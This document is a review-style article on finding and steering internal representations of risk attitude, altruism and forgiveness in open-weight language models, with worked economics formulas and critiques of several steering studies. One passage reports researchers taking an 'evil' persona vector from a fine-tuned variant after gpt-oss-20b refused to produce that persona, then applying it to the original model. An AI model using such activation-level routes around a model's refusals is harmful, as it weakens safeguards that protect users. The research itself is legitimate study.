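# Internal representations of risk attitude and social preference in language models, and steering them

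## Economic choice tasks and the internal activations of language models

Economists measure people's attitudes to risk and to the welfare of others with standard tasks, such as choosing between a sure sum and a gamble or deciding how to divide $100 with a stranger. In recent years, researchers have given the same tasks to large language models. In newer work, they also search a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, for patterns tied to caution, generosity or selfishness. They then alter those patterns and record how the model's choices change.

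A language model that gives away half of $100 or refuses a gamble may be acting on an internal preference, or only responding to the wording of the prompt. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for altruism. A generous split may come from a pattern the model has learned for social decisions in general, or from cues specific to one game. Both explanations fit the same choice, but they predict different behaviour on the next prompt. There is some reason to suspect the wording, since Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, cite work in which the preferences estimated from models' choices shifted with the framing. More data on choices would not settle the matter by itself, because entirely different internal mechanisms can produce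 the same behaviour, as Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*.

These experiments require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers generally have only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the results therefore come from models released in 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. It is unclear whether the results hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026.

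### Choosing between a sure sum and a gamble

An agent's risk attitude is how it chooses between a sure amount and a gamble. In the lottery Fan and colleagues use, the model chooses between a guaranteed 50 units of play money and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning n units and a 50% chance of winning nothing. A gamble's expected value is its average payout over many plays, calculated by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results. When n = 100, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 = 50, the same as the sure amount.

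Few people value a 50% chance of 100 units and a sure 50 units equally. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount an agent would accept in its place. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) classifies agents by comparing this amount with the gamble's expected value. An agent whose certainty equivalent for this gamble is 25 is risk-averse, because 25 is less than the expected value of 50. An agent with a certainty equivalent of 50 is risk-neutral, and one with a higher certainty equivalent is risk-seeking.

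A utility function compresses many such choices into one number. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, use a common form:

u(x) = x^(1−r)

Here x is the money received and r is the degree of risk aversion. r is negative for a risk-seeking agent, zero for a risk-neutral one and positive for a risk-averse one. At r = 1, the natural logarithm replaces the formula. The agent picks the option with the higher expected utility. With r = 0.5, the utility of a sum is its square root, so the 100-unit gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. The sure sum with the same utility is 5² = 25, the certainty equivalent in the example above.

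The same arithmetic gives the switching point, the prize at which an agent chooses the gamble and the sure amount equally often. Here it is n = 50 × 2^(1/(1−r)), which is 100 for a risk-neutral agent, about 119 for r = 0.2, and 200 for r = 0.5. Fan and colleagues vary n between 10 and 180, so agents with r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 would both refuse every gamble, and the task cannot be used to distinguish them. When the prize is 50 or less, the gamble is a dominated option. It can never pay more than the sure amount and may pay nothing, so no risk attitude justifies taking it. If a model starts to take it after an intervention, something besides its risk attitude has changed.

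Holt and Laury kept the prizes fixed and varied the odds. Their subjects made ten choices between a safer lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one paying $3.85 or $0.10, with the chance of the higher prize rising from one in ten to certainty. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one. Someone who switches after six safe choices has a coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, between 0.41 and 0.68.

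They also found that people became sharply more risk-averse when large prizes were paid in cash, while scaling up hypothetical prizes made little difference. Because a model is never paid, its choices are most naturally compared with those of people answering hypothetically. If a model chooses differently from people who gambled for real money, the money may explain part of the difference.

A number like r is useful because it predicts how an agent will choose between new options. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) includes a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. An agent with r = 0.5 values the gamble at only $1, although its expected value is $10, and should take the $5. Suppose a model instead takes this gamble, but prefers a sure $30 to an even chance of $100. The first choice requires an r below 0.23 and the second an r above 0.42, so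 no single value fits both. Overweighting small probabilities could explain the pair, and *Sparks of Rationality* fits a separate function for such distortions. But each added parameter allows more patterns of choice to fit, which makes it easier for a model to qualify as having preferences.

### Dividing money with someone else

Social preference is the weight an agent's choices give to what others receive. It includes altruism, which means valuing any gain to another person, and a dislike of unequal outcomes. Most of the evidence comes from four games.

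In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous second player. The recipient makes no decision, so a dictator who cares only about money gives nothing.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of the $100. If the responder accepts, the players split the money as proposed, and otherwise both get nothing.

In the trust game, an investor sends any part of $100 to a second player, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player then returns as much of the tripled money as they like, or none.

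In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common account that pays every member equally. Zhang and colleagues use four players with $20 each. Each player receives 50 cents for every dollar in the account, so contributing $1 costs the giver a net 50 cents and pays the group $2 in total.

The dictator game gives the clearest measure of social preference of these games, because the other player can't affect the outcome. A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer half out of fairness or out of fear of rejection. An investor may send money out of generosity or in the hope of getting more back. The responder's decision in the ultimatum game is also ambiguous. Fan and colleagues use acceptance and rejection as their measure of altruism, but a responder who accepts $10 out of $100 gains $10 and leaves the proposer with $90, so a pure money-maximiser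 and a pure altruist would both accept.

A formula that economists often apply to all these games comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They assume that some people dislike inequality in either direction, though they dislike it more when they are the ones who come off worse. For two players, with x₁ the agent's own money and x₂ the other player's, the agent's utility is

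U = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The parameter α, often called envy, is the utility the agent loses for each dollar the other player is ahead, and β, often called guilt, is the utility it loses for each dollar it is ahead itself. Fehr and Schmidt require that β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1, but put no upper limit on α. They exclude β = 1 because an agent with that value would throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead, which they find very implausible.

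Apply this to a dictator with $100 who gives away s dollars, where s is at most 50. The dictator keeps 100 − s, the recipient has s, and the dictator is ahead by 100 − 2s. Utility is therefore

U = (100 − s) − β(100 − 2s) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

This is a straight line in s with slope 2β − 1. If β is below 0.5, the slope is negative and the best gift is zero. If β is above 0.5, utility rises until the gift reaches $50, then falls, because the recipient is now ahead and each extra dollar increases the dictator's envy as well as costing them money. The linear form therefore predicts gifts of either nothing or exactly half, except that a dictator with β = 0.5 is indifferent between all gifts from $0 to $50.

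In one of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% of dictators gave something between nothing and half. They concede that the data clearly refute the prediction that dictators give either nothing or exactly half, and they propose making the penalty for being ahead grow faster than the lead itself. For example, with a squared penalty of weight k, a dictator who gives a share g of the total has utility U = (1 − g) − k(1 − 2g)². The best share is then g = 1/2 − 1/(8k) whenever k exceeds 1/4, so a dictator with k = 0.5 gives a quarter. The revised formula allows intermediate gifts, but it rules out fewer outcomes.

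The plain dictator game also cannot separate altruism from a taste for equality, since both can lead to a gift. Changing the price of giving separates them. In one version that Zhang and colleagues gave their model, the recipient gets four dollars for every dollar given up. A gift of $20 then leaves each player with $80, and a Fehr–Schmidt dictator never gives more than that. An altruist who values each dollar in the other player's hands at 30 cents gives nothing in the ordinary game, but gives the entire $100 in this version, because each dollar given up is now worth $1.20 to them.

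The envy parameter α does not affect the dictator's best gift, but it determines which offers a responder accepts in the ultimatum game. A responder offered a share s below one half gets utility s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and zero from rejecting, and so accepts when s is at least α/(1 + 2α). With α = 1, the responder accepts only offers of at least a third of the money.

The theory uses the same two parameters in every game, so it makes predictions from one game to another. Fehr and Schmidt suggest testing this by estimating a person's parameters in one experiment and checking whether they fit the same person's behaviour in other games. In the public goods game that Zhang and colleagues use, the linear theory predicts that anyone with β below 0.5 contributes nothing, the same threshold as in the dictator game. An agent that gives nothing as a dictator but contributes to the common account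 either contradicts the theory or has no fixed β.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Sun and Zhang (2026) study a Qwen model with 28 layers in *Persona Vectors in Games*, and Zhang and colleagues study a Llama model with 32. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In early layers this vector mostly reflects the token itself, and in later layers it also holds information about context, such as the game and role being played. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, then picks or samples one.

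Researchers can read a choice from the model's next-token probabilities. For a gamble with options labelled A and B, Zhu and colleagues take the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to sum to one. Zhang and colleagues ask the model, as dictator, for a whole number of dollars. They take the ten most likely next tokens, keep those that are valid gifts, and compute the average gift weighted by probability. This is more informative than a single sampled answer, but the average can mislead. A model that puts 70% of its probability on 50 and 30% on 0 has an average gift of $35, an amount it would never name. Researchers therefore need to check the whole distribution before counting an intermediate average as evidence against the linear theory. Sun and Zhang instead let the model write out its decision with a brief justification, which lets them check whether the stated reasons match the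 amount given, and sometimes they do not.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a label from an activation, such as whether the prompt called for a selfish or a generous player, or whether the language model chose the gamble. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. If the total predicts the label on examples the probe was not trained on, the activation contains information about that label. The weights also form a vector, which defines a direction in the space of possible activations.

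Computing a contrast vector is a simpler way to find a direction. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts or responses, such as altruistic and non-altruistic ones, average the activations within each set at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other. The subtraction roughly cancels what the sets have in common and leaves all their average differences, which may include more than the intended trait. Researchers often create the two sets with persona prompts, which are instructions that assign a trait, such as "You are a selfish decision maker".

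Steering uses a direction to intervene. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the residual stream h at a chosen layer by

h' = h + c·v

where v is the steering vector and c, the steering coefficient, is a number that sets the strength and sign of the push. If v points from selfish to generous activations, a positive c pushes toward generosity, a negative c away from it, and c = 0 leaves the model alone. The prompt and the model's parameters stay as they were. The size of c has no meaning apart from the length of v: Zhu and colleagues scale their vectors to length one and use coefficients of up to 900 in either direction, while Sun and Zhang leave the difference between averages at its natural length and stop at 5. Comparing the two numbers tells one nothing about who pushed harder.

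Both probes and contrast vectors begin with a trait that the researcher has named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary and each f says how strongly that feature is active. Training forces nearly all the f values to zero for any given input, so that a handful of features account for the activation. Many of these turn out to respond to something recognisable, and an experimenter can turn one up or down and watch the output. The names of features are a human addition, however. Researchers infer them from the inputs that activate a feature or the words it promotes, and a feature labelled "risk" may respond to talk about danger just as readily as to a gamble.

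Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. Zhang and colleagues run the dictator game once with a generous persona and once with a selfish one, then repeat the selfish run with selected activations replaced by those from the generous run. If the model then gives more, those activations contribute to the generous persona's effect on giving. Patching inserts activations that the model itself produced on a nearly identical prompt, whereas steering with a large c can push the residual stream to values that never occur in ordinary use. However, patching needs a matched second run, while a steering vector works on any prompt.

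### Decoding, control and preference

These tools can support three claims of increasing strength, which are easy to run together.

The weakest claim is that information about a trait can be decoded from the activations. A successful probe establishes this, but it may show little else. For example, a probe trained to distinguish prompts containing the word "generous" from prompts containing the word "selfish" could reach perfect accuracy by detecting the words themselves, which any model that processes English must represent somewhere. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information when it picks a number.

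An activation controls a choice if changing the activation changes the choice. Steering and patching test this directly, so they provide evidence beyond correlations. But they don't show how a steering vector changes the choice. For example, a vector that only made the token "50" more likely would raise a stingy dictator's gifts without involving the recipient's welfare. The version of the dictator game with a fourfold multiplier could reveal this, because a push toward equality should move gifts toward $20, a push toward altruism should move them well past $20, and a push toward the number 50 should move them to $50 whatever the multiplier.

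The strongest claim is that the direction works as a lasting preference that exists before a task and guides the model's choices in it. Tak and colleagues define a coherent preference as a stable ordering over alternatives that does not depend on framing or on how it is elicited. By that standard, a direction should have the same kind of effect when the experimenter rewords the game or asks for a price instead of a choice. It should also transfer, meaning that a direction derived in one task has the predicted effect in another, much as a person's β should carry over from the dictator game to the public goods game. Finally, it should account for choices made without a persona prompt, because a vector that separates two assigned roles may describe only how the model plays those roles. Even without steering, Tak and colleagues found that models answering without written-out reasoning often failed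 basic axioms of rational choice, and they concluded that fitting utility functions to such models has no proper foundation. A steering vector may move such a model's choices quite reliably, but r or β estimated before and after would not measure a preference.

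## Finding an altruism direction by contrasting prompts

Sun and Zhang found a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B by having the model answer moral questions, sometimes with instructions to put others first and sometimes with instructions to look after oneself, and averaging the difference in its activations. They then added this difference to the residual stream while the model played economic games such as the dictator game. Because the vector comes from moral questions rather than games, any change in giving is a modest case of transfer.

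### Building the vector

The method starts from a short description of the trait. The description of altruism covers responses that stress benefits to other people, often at some cost to the speaker and with nothing expected in return. Sun and Zhang used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering time. Qwen answered each dilemma under five altruistic and five non-altruistic prefixes (instructions placed before the question), for a total of 500 combinations of dilemma and prefix.

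The altruistic prefixes call for self-sacrifice, but the opposing "selfish" prefixes are mild, and none calls for greed. One recommends reciprocity and fair exchange, and another recommends helping people when it requires little sacrifice or when one can expect something in return. Several prefixes of both kinds tell the model what to advise whoever faces the dilemma. The vector therefore contrasts advice to sacrifice oneself with advice to be prudent.

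A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, then rated every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50, which removed cases where Qwen didn't follow its instruction. The same judge later rated the steered answers, which Sun and Zhang acknowledge is potentially circular.

For each answer they kept, they ran the text back through Qwen and averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the answer. With pᵢ as the average for the altruistic answer in pair i, nᵢ as the average for the other answer and N as the number of pairs, the vector is

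v = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ)

Both answers in a pair address the same dilemma, so little of the dilemma remains in v, and averaging over several wordings reduces the effect of any one wording. But v could still include concern for others, a warm tone, the vocabulary of giving, and some trace of the instruction to be selfless.

The calculation gives one vector per layer. Sun and Zhang used the vector from layer 20 of 28, where they found the effects stable and easy to interpret. A persona vector is a direction built this way from a description of a trait.

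### Steering in six games

The test games include the dictator, ultimatum and trust games. In a fourth game, two players each take up to 100 fish from a shared lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 in total. The fifth is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In the sixth, the apology game, the model has already cost the other player $100 and decides how much of $100 to transfer as reparation.

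Steering at c = 3 raised Qwen's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55. Qwen also offered more in the ultimatum and apology games and cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma.

An average of $55 means some gifts were above $50, which is more than a Fehr–Schmidt dictator would give, so a stronger dislike of inequality can't explain the whole shift. Altruism could explain it, but so could a general push toward large gifts. If the $15 average came from a mix of $50 gifts and no gifts, steering may mostly have changed how often the model gives rather than how much it gives.

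Steering away from altruism had much less effect. Choices became slightly more self-interested down to c = −2, but below that, offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Part of the asymmetry arises because a dictator who gives $15 can cut the gift by only $15 but can raise it by $85. That doesn't explain why offers rose, and a low starting point doesn't always prevent a cut. Zhang and colleagues reduced giving in Llama by subtracting a generous–selfish vector, even in a trust game where the model initially sent only about a sixth of its money.

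Palmer (2025) also used control vectors, another name for steering vectors, to make models keep more money in dictator-style games. Persona prompts had less effect. Most of the models favoured equal splits to begin with, which left more room to reduce their giving. The weak effect of negative steering in Qwen is therefore probably specific to this model or this vector. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Another possible reason is the mild wording of the non-altruistic prefixes, because subtracting a vector that contrasts sacrifice with prudence need not produce greed.

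As c approached 5 or −5, Qwen's answers became less varied, its reasoning stopped matching its final choice, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Strong positive steering also made its language grandiose. Sun and Zhang therefore base most of their analysis on coefficients between −3 and 3. The rise in offers at coefficients below −2 is at the edge of that range.

A similar limit appears in other models. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient grew, the target trait generally became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 79 and 82 for the two models they prompted instead. Doubling a coefficient may therefore make the output incoherent or irrelevant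 without strengthening the trait.

### When words and choices diverge

Steering changed Qwen's wording as well as how much it gave. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 0.2 times per response without steering, 1.5 times at c = −3 and 0.02 times at c = 3. The word "kind" rose from almost never to 1.1 times per response at c = 3. Negative steering thus made Qwen write far more like a payoff-maximiser in a range where stronger steering no longer made its gifts smaller.

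In the apology game, the judge's altruism ratings tripled between c = 0 and c = 5, but the money offered rose by only half. A researcher who looked only at the ratings would have greatly overestimated the change in behaviour.

The gap was wider for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector by the same method, contrasting prefixes that urged second chances with prefixes that urged accountability and caution. They tested it in eight scenarios, including trust games in which the other player had previously returned nothing. Positive steering raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in every scenario, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust games, a game about costly punishment and a game where it had to choose a partner.

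The written answers help explain the trust games. Under strong steering, Qwen wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent around $30 as a cautious sign of trust. Without steering, it more often sympathised with the other player's difficulties and mentioned what it might gain by investing. The judge rated the talk of rebuilding trust as highly forgiving, even though Qwen sent less money than it did without steering.

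The amount sent may be a poor measure of forgiveness, since an investor can forgive a past betrayal and still doubt that the money will come back. The result of the punishment game is harder to explain this way. In that game, the other player has taken an extra $15 from a shared pool, and the model can pay $5 to make them lose $15. The game is played once, so punishing brings no later benefit, and a more forgiving player should do it less.

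A likely reason for the divergence is how the vector is made. Sun and Zhang average activations over every token of an answer, and most of those tokens belong to explanation and advice. The resulting direction may capture the wording of forgiving advice better than the choice a forgiving player makes. Steering then changes the argument the model writes, but a sympathetic argument about rebuilding trust can still end in a small transfer.

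In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the same gap more systematically for risk. They steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B, while the models answered questionnaires about themselves or did two tasks. The player turns over cards in one task and pumps up a balloon in the other, and each further card or pump brings more reward and more risk of loss. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than the effects of random vectors.

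Five of their methods built vectors from descriptions of people, either as risk-takers or by general personality, and one of the five followed the persona-vector recipe. These vectors changed the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire (five methods, four models and two questionnaires). They did not change the models' behaviour in the tasks in any of the 40 corresponding combinations. Vectors built from a model's own choices in a task had large effects on behaviour but weak, inconsistent effects on self-description. By combining one vector of each kind with opposite signs, the researchers could make a model's self-description more cautious and its choices riskier.

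These results seem to conflict with the rise from $15 to $55, because the altruism vector also came from instructions about a trait and did change behaviour. The traits differ, but how the studies measured choices may matter more. Kocielnik and colleagues took choices directly from the probabilities of the answer tokens, with no written reasoning. In Sun and Zhang's games, Qwen wrote a justification along with its decision, so steering may have changed the amount by changing the justification. Running the dictator game with the same vector, but reading the gift from the token probabilities, would test this.

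### What the model expects of others

An investment in the trust game can reflect optimism about the other player as well as generosity. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for the model's expectations of other people. They told Qwen in some prefixes to assume that people are generous and in others to assume that people are self-interested, then contrasted the two sets to get a vector for expected altruism. They made one for expected forgiveness the same way.

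Sun and Zhang also reversed the roles in the games, so that Qwen predicted how much the other player would give it instead of deciding how much to give. The expectation vectors moved these predictions more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and more reliably in the intended direction. They conclude that the model represents its own tendencies and those of others in partly distinct ways. If so, steering might make an agent more generous without making it more trusting.

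However, the expectation vectors might have an advantage simply because they come from text that predicts other people's behaviour, and the test is also a prediction task. The games are a better test. Steering altruism itself should raise both investments in the trust game and gifts in the dictator game, while steering expected altruism should raise only the investments.

### Separating one attribute from the others

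In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) studied how facts about the person the model is playing, such as their gender, affect giving. An altruism vector is instead derived from instructions about how to behave. Ma's experiments use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a dictator game with transfers of up to $20, in which a transfer of $10 leaves both players with $30.

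Each prompt specified the dictator's gender and age (20 to 60), whether the dictator would meet the recipient afterwards, and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it. Ma randomised these four attributes over 1,000 trials and, as a check, asked the model to calculate the final totals. Ma analysed only the 571 trials in which the model did so correctly. The model gave half in 371 of these and nothing in the other 200, which are the two gifts that the linear Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts.

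Framing had the largest effect in a logistic regression, which estimates how each attribute changes the odds of a gift. The odds were 2.88 times as high when the prompt allowed only giving, and 2.26 times as high when the players would meet. They were 1.24 times as high for a female persona, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.256). Age had almost no effect.

To get a gender vector, Ma averaged the residual stream over trials with one gender and subtracted the average for the other. Because the remaining attributes vary at random, their effects roughly cancel. The vectors for two attributes may still overlap, for example if the model associates "female" with being younger. Ma removes the overlap by subtracting the part of the gender vector g that lies along the age vector a:

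g′ = g − [(g · a) / (a · a)] a

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For example, if g = (3, 1) and a = (2, 0), the fraction is 6/4 = 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 × (2, 0) from g leaves g′ = (0, 1), which has no component along a.

The next step measures how far the attribute pushes the model toward giving. Ma subtracts the average activation in trials where the model gave nothing from the average where it gave $10, which yields a decision vector d. The projection of g′ onto d is

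q = [(g′ · d) / (d · d)] d

If the inner product of g′ and d is positive, the attribute pushes toward a gift, and a longer q means a stronger push. In the example, d = (1, 2) and q = 0.4 × (1, 2) = (0.4, 0.8).

Framing mattered most by this measure, and its vector pointed in almost the same direction as the decision vector. The gender vector was moderately aligned with the decision vector, but its projection was tiny once Ma had removed the overlap with other attributes. The close match for framing may arise because the model gave more often when it could only give. Trials that ended in a gift therefore contained more of those prompts, so the decision vector would include part of the difference between the two framings. Ma's randomisation of the attributes doesn't prevent this, because the model's decisions can't be randomised.

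For steering, Ma injected q instead of g′ because the full attribute vector might also change the model's style or reasoning, while q contains only the part relevant to the decision. But this undoes the separation, because every projection onto d is a multiple of d, so the injected vectors for gender and age differ only in length and sign. In the example, g′ had no component along the age vector, but q = (0.4, 0.8) does. The intervention therefore pushes the model toward or away from giving, and gender only determines the size of the push.

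Ma tested 61 values of the steering coefficient c, from −30 to 30, at each of 31 layers. This gave 1,891 settings, and Ma ran 1,000 trials for each. The regression coefficient for "female" measured the gap in giving between female and male personas. This gap was statistically significant in 320 settings (17%). In 315 of those it was positive, between 0.32 and 0.66, even where a negative c should have reduced it. The correlation between c and the measured gap was below 0.05 in absolute value.

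Ma concludes that a researcher can pick a setting that produces the desired effect, but acknowledges that the settings show no clear pattern and that the method misses complex interactions inside the model. A simpler explanation is that the injections never changed the gap in giving between male and female personas. Ma added the same vector for both, and if the vector raises giving equally for both, the gap stays the same.

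The results fit this explanation well. Before any injection, the coefficient was 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19. If its true value were 0.18 in every setting and steering did nothing, about 17% of estimates from samples of this size would still be significant by chance, and nearly all of those would be positive. The number of usable trials also varied between settings about as much as chance alone would produce. A setting chosen for its measured effect may therefore owe that effect to chance, and the effect would probably be smaller in a new sample.

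Ma also reports that in 284 of the 320 significant settings, only the female coefficient was significantly affected, and takes this as evidence that the attributes can be steered separately. But injections that had no effect would also leave the other coefficients unchanged. A better test would inject g′ itself, or check whether the overall rate of giving rises with c. The extraction method is still useful, since randomising the prompts removes many differences that hand-written prefixes leave in, but the study provides little evidence that injecting its gender vector changes how gender affects giving.

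### An instructed role or the model's own disposition

The main objection to a vector built from contrasting prompts is that it may represent an instruction. Qwen gave altruistic answers to the 50 dilemmas because it was following an instruction in a prefix. If the vector captures being told to be selfless, adding it during a game is like adding the same instruction to the prompt. The rise to $55 would then show that Qwen can play a generous character, which was already clear from its answers to the dilemmas. It would be weak evidence of how much Qwen values other people's gains when nobody assigns it a role.

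Some evidence supports treating prompts and steering as two ways of doing the same thing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model both as changes in the probability p that a language model assigns to a persona. In simplified form,

log[p / (1 − p)] = default + evidence from the prompt + k · c

where the default is the log-odds of the persona before any prompt or steering, and k measures how strongly the vector acts. Suppose a persona has a probability of 10%, which is a log-odds of about −2.2. Steering that adds 2.2 raises it to 50%, and another 2.2 raises it to 90%. Examples in the prompt that add the same amounts have the same effect.

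Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, preceded by up to 128 example answers. At held-out steering strengths, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. This is strong evidence that steering and examples combine according to the formula, at least for agreement with short statements. Models could still have dispositions of their own. In this account, a disposition would be the default term, which one can observe only when nobody has assigned a role.

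Sun and Zhang compared 50 answers per game from each of eleven conditions: five altruistic prefixes, five self-interested prefixes and no prefix. They projected each answer onto the altruism vector v by taking the inner product of its average activation with v. Altruistic prefixes produced higher projections and higher ratings from the judge than self-interested ones. With no prefix, both measures were about as low as with the self-interested prefixes.

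Sun and Zhang offer two interpretations. Qwen may be self-interested by default, which would fit its average gift of $15, or the vector may register only altruism, with selfishness lying along another direction. The role objection adds a third, in which the vector registers an instruction to be selfless. Neither the plain prompt nor the self-interested ones contain such an instruction, so both would score low whatever the model's own inclinations were. All three interpretations are compatible with the weak effect of negative steering, since subtracting the vector would change little if the default already sits at the low end of the direction.

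The size of a steering effect doesn't establish whether a trait is part of a model's ordinary behaviour, and a large effect can suggest that it isn't. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if the model already expresses it strongly and steering adds little, and steerable if the model expresses it less strongly until steering amplifies it. Steering most increased traits that the models' helpful defaults exclude, such as hyperbole and sycophancy. By this classification, the large increase in Qwen's giving suggests that altruism was latent in the model and not part of its ordinary behaviour.

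There is also evidence that a vector can be more than a stored instruction. Gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples of an "evil" persona, so Zeng and colleagues could not build that vector from its answers. They took one from a fine-tuned variant instead, and it worked in the original model, so the direction was available even though the model would not adopt the persona when asked. When Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on a Llama model, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A vector that only replaced a role prompt should have done about as well as the prompt in both cases. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify general tendencies but cannot supply the knowledge a specific character requires. Even so, a model may not act by default on a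 tendency that a vector can amplify.

A more direct test would use only answers written without a prefix. If Qwen plays the same dictator game 50 times, its gifts will usually vary. If the answers with larger projections onto the vector also contain larger gifts, the vector would be tracking generosity that the model was not instructed to show. Sun and Zhang compare averages between prompts and between games, which cannot show this. Researchers can also avoid the problem by building the vector from choices the model makes with no role assigned.

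## Finding a risk direction from the model's own choices

Researchers can measure how a model chooses with no role assigned, then look for activations that predict those choices. Because this method doesn't describe the trait to the model, the resulting vector can't contain a trace of such a description. In the card and balloon tasks of Kocielnik and colleagues, the median effect of these vectors on behaviour was about 42 times the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors, compared with about 6 times for vectors built from instructions to take or avoid risk in the task.

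A model with no assigned role presumably has much the same risk attitude on every trial, so its choices differ mainly because the options differ. A direction that predicts those choices may therefore represent the options instead of the attitude.

### A chain of 3,000 choices

Zhu and colleagues measured Gemma-2-9B's preferences using gambles that pay $0, $50 or $100, varying only the probabilities. Since the three probabilities add up to one, every gamble is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes.

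Each prompt gave Gemma two gambles, and it answered "A" or "B". The gamble it chose stayed for the next round, and a new one, drawn uniformly from the whole triangle, replaced the other. The order of the two gambles was random. The prompt contained no history, so each choice depended only on the current pair. The chain ran for 3,000 choices.

This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution that one can't write down directly. Here the distribution is π, which gives more weight to gambles that Gemma likes more. If the current gamble is z and the new one is z′, the method assumes that Gemma switches with probability

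A(z′, z) = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

Suppose z has a 10% chance of $100 and z′ has a 40% chance, and that π is three times as high for z′. Gemma then switches from z to z′ with probability 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. If z′ is the current gamble and z is the challenger, Gemma switches back with probability 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. The flows between the two gambles balance when the chain spends three times as long at z′ as at z, since 1 × 0.75 = 3 × 0.25. The experimenter doesn't need to know π beforehand and can recover it by counting how often the winning gamble falls in each region of the triangle, then smoothing the counts.

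The rule requires consistent choices. If Gemma prefers one gamble to a second by odds of 3 to 1, and the second to a third by 2 to 1, it must prefer the first to the third by 6 to 1. A model that violates this still produces a map of the triangle, but the map's heights no longer measure preference in the intended sense. This is a concern because Zhu and colleagues told Gemma not to explain its reasoning, and Tak and colleagues found that models that answered without writing out their reasoning often broke basic axioms of choice.

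Zhu and colleagues also concluded that two standard theories of human choice did not capture Gemma's preferences, even qualitatively. Expected utility theory predicts straight, parallel lines of equally attractive gambles, and cumulative prospect theory, which allows for people distorting probabilities, predicts lines that fan out. Gemma's map matched neither prediction, so a single parameter such as r would describe its preferences poorly.

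### From preferences to a steering vector

To link the map to activations, Zhu and colleagues offered Gemma each gamble on its own and asked for one word on how much it appealed. They recorded the residual stream and fitted a regression that predicts π from the numbers in it:

π(z) ≈ b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

The steering vector consists of the weights from a Lasso regression, scaled to unit length. Lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

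They compared this vector with two others. For the certainty-equivalent vector, they told Gemma that it had $100 and asked for the most it would pay to play each gamble. Strictly speaking, this is a buying price rather than a certainty equivalent, but it serves the same purpose. They ran the same regression on the same activations, with these prices in place of π.

The two vectors should be similar if both measures capture one preference. Their correlation rose from −0.63 at layer 1, near the input, to 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41, near the output. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because when several entries of an activation hold the same information, the Lasso may keep one and drop the others more or less arbitrarily. But that can't explain the strongly negative correlation at layer 1.

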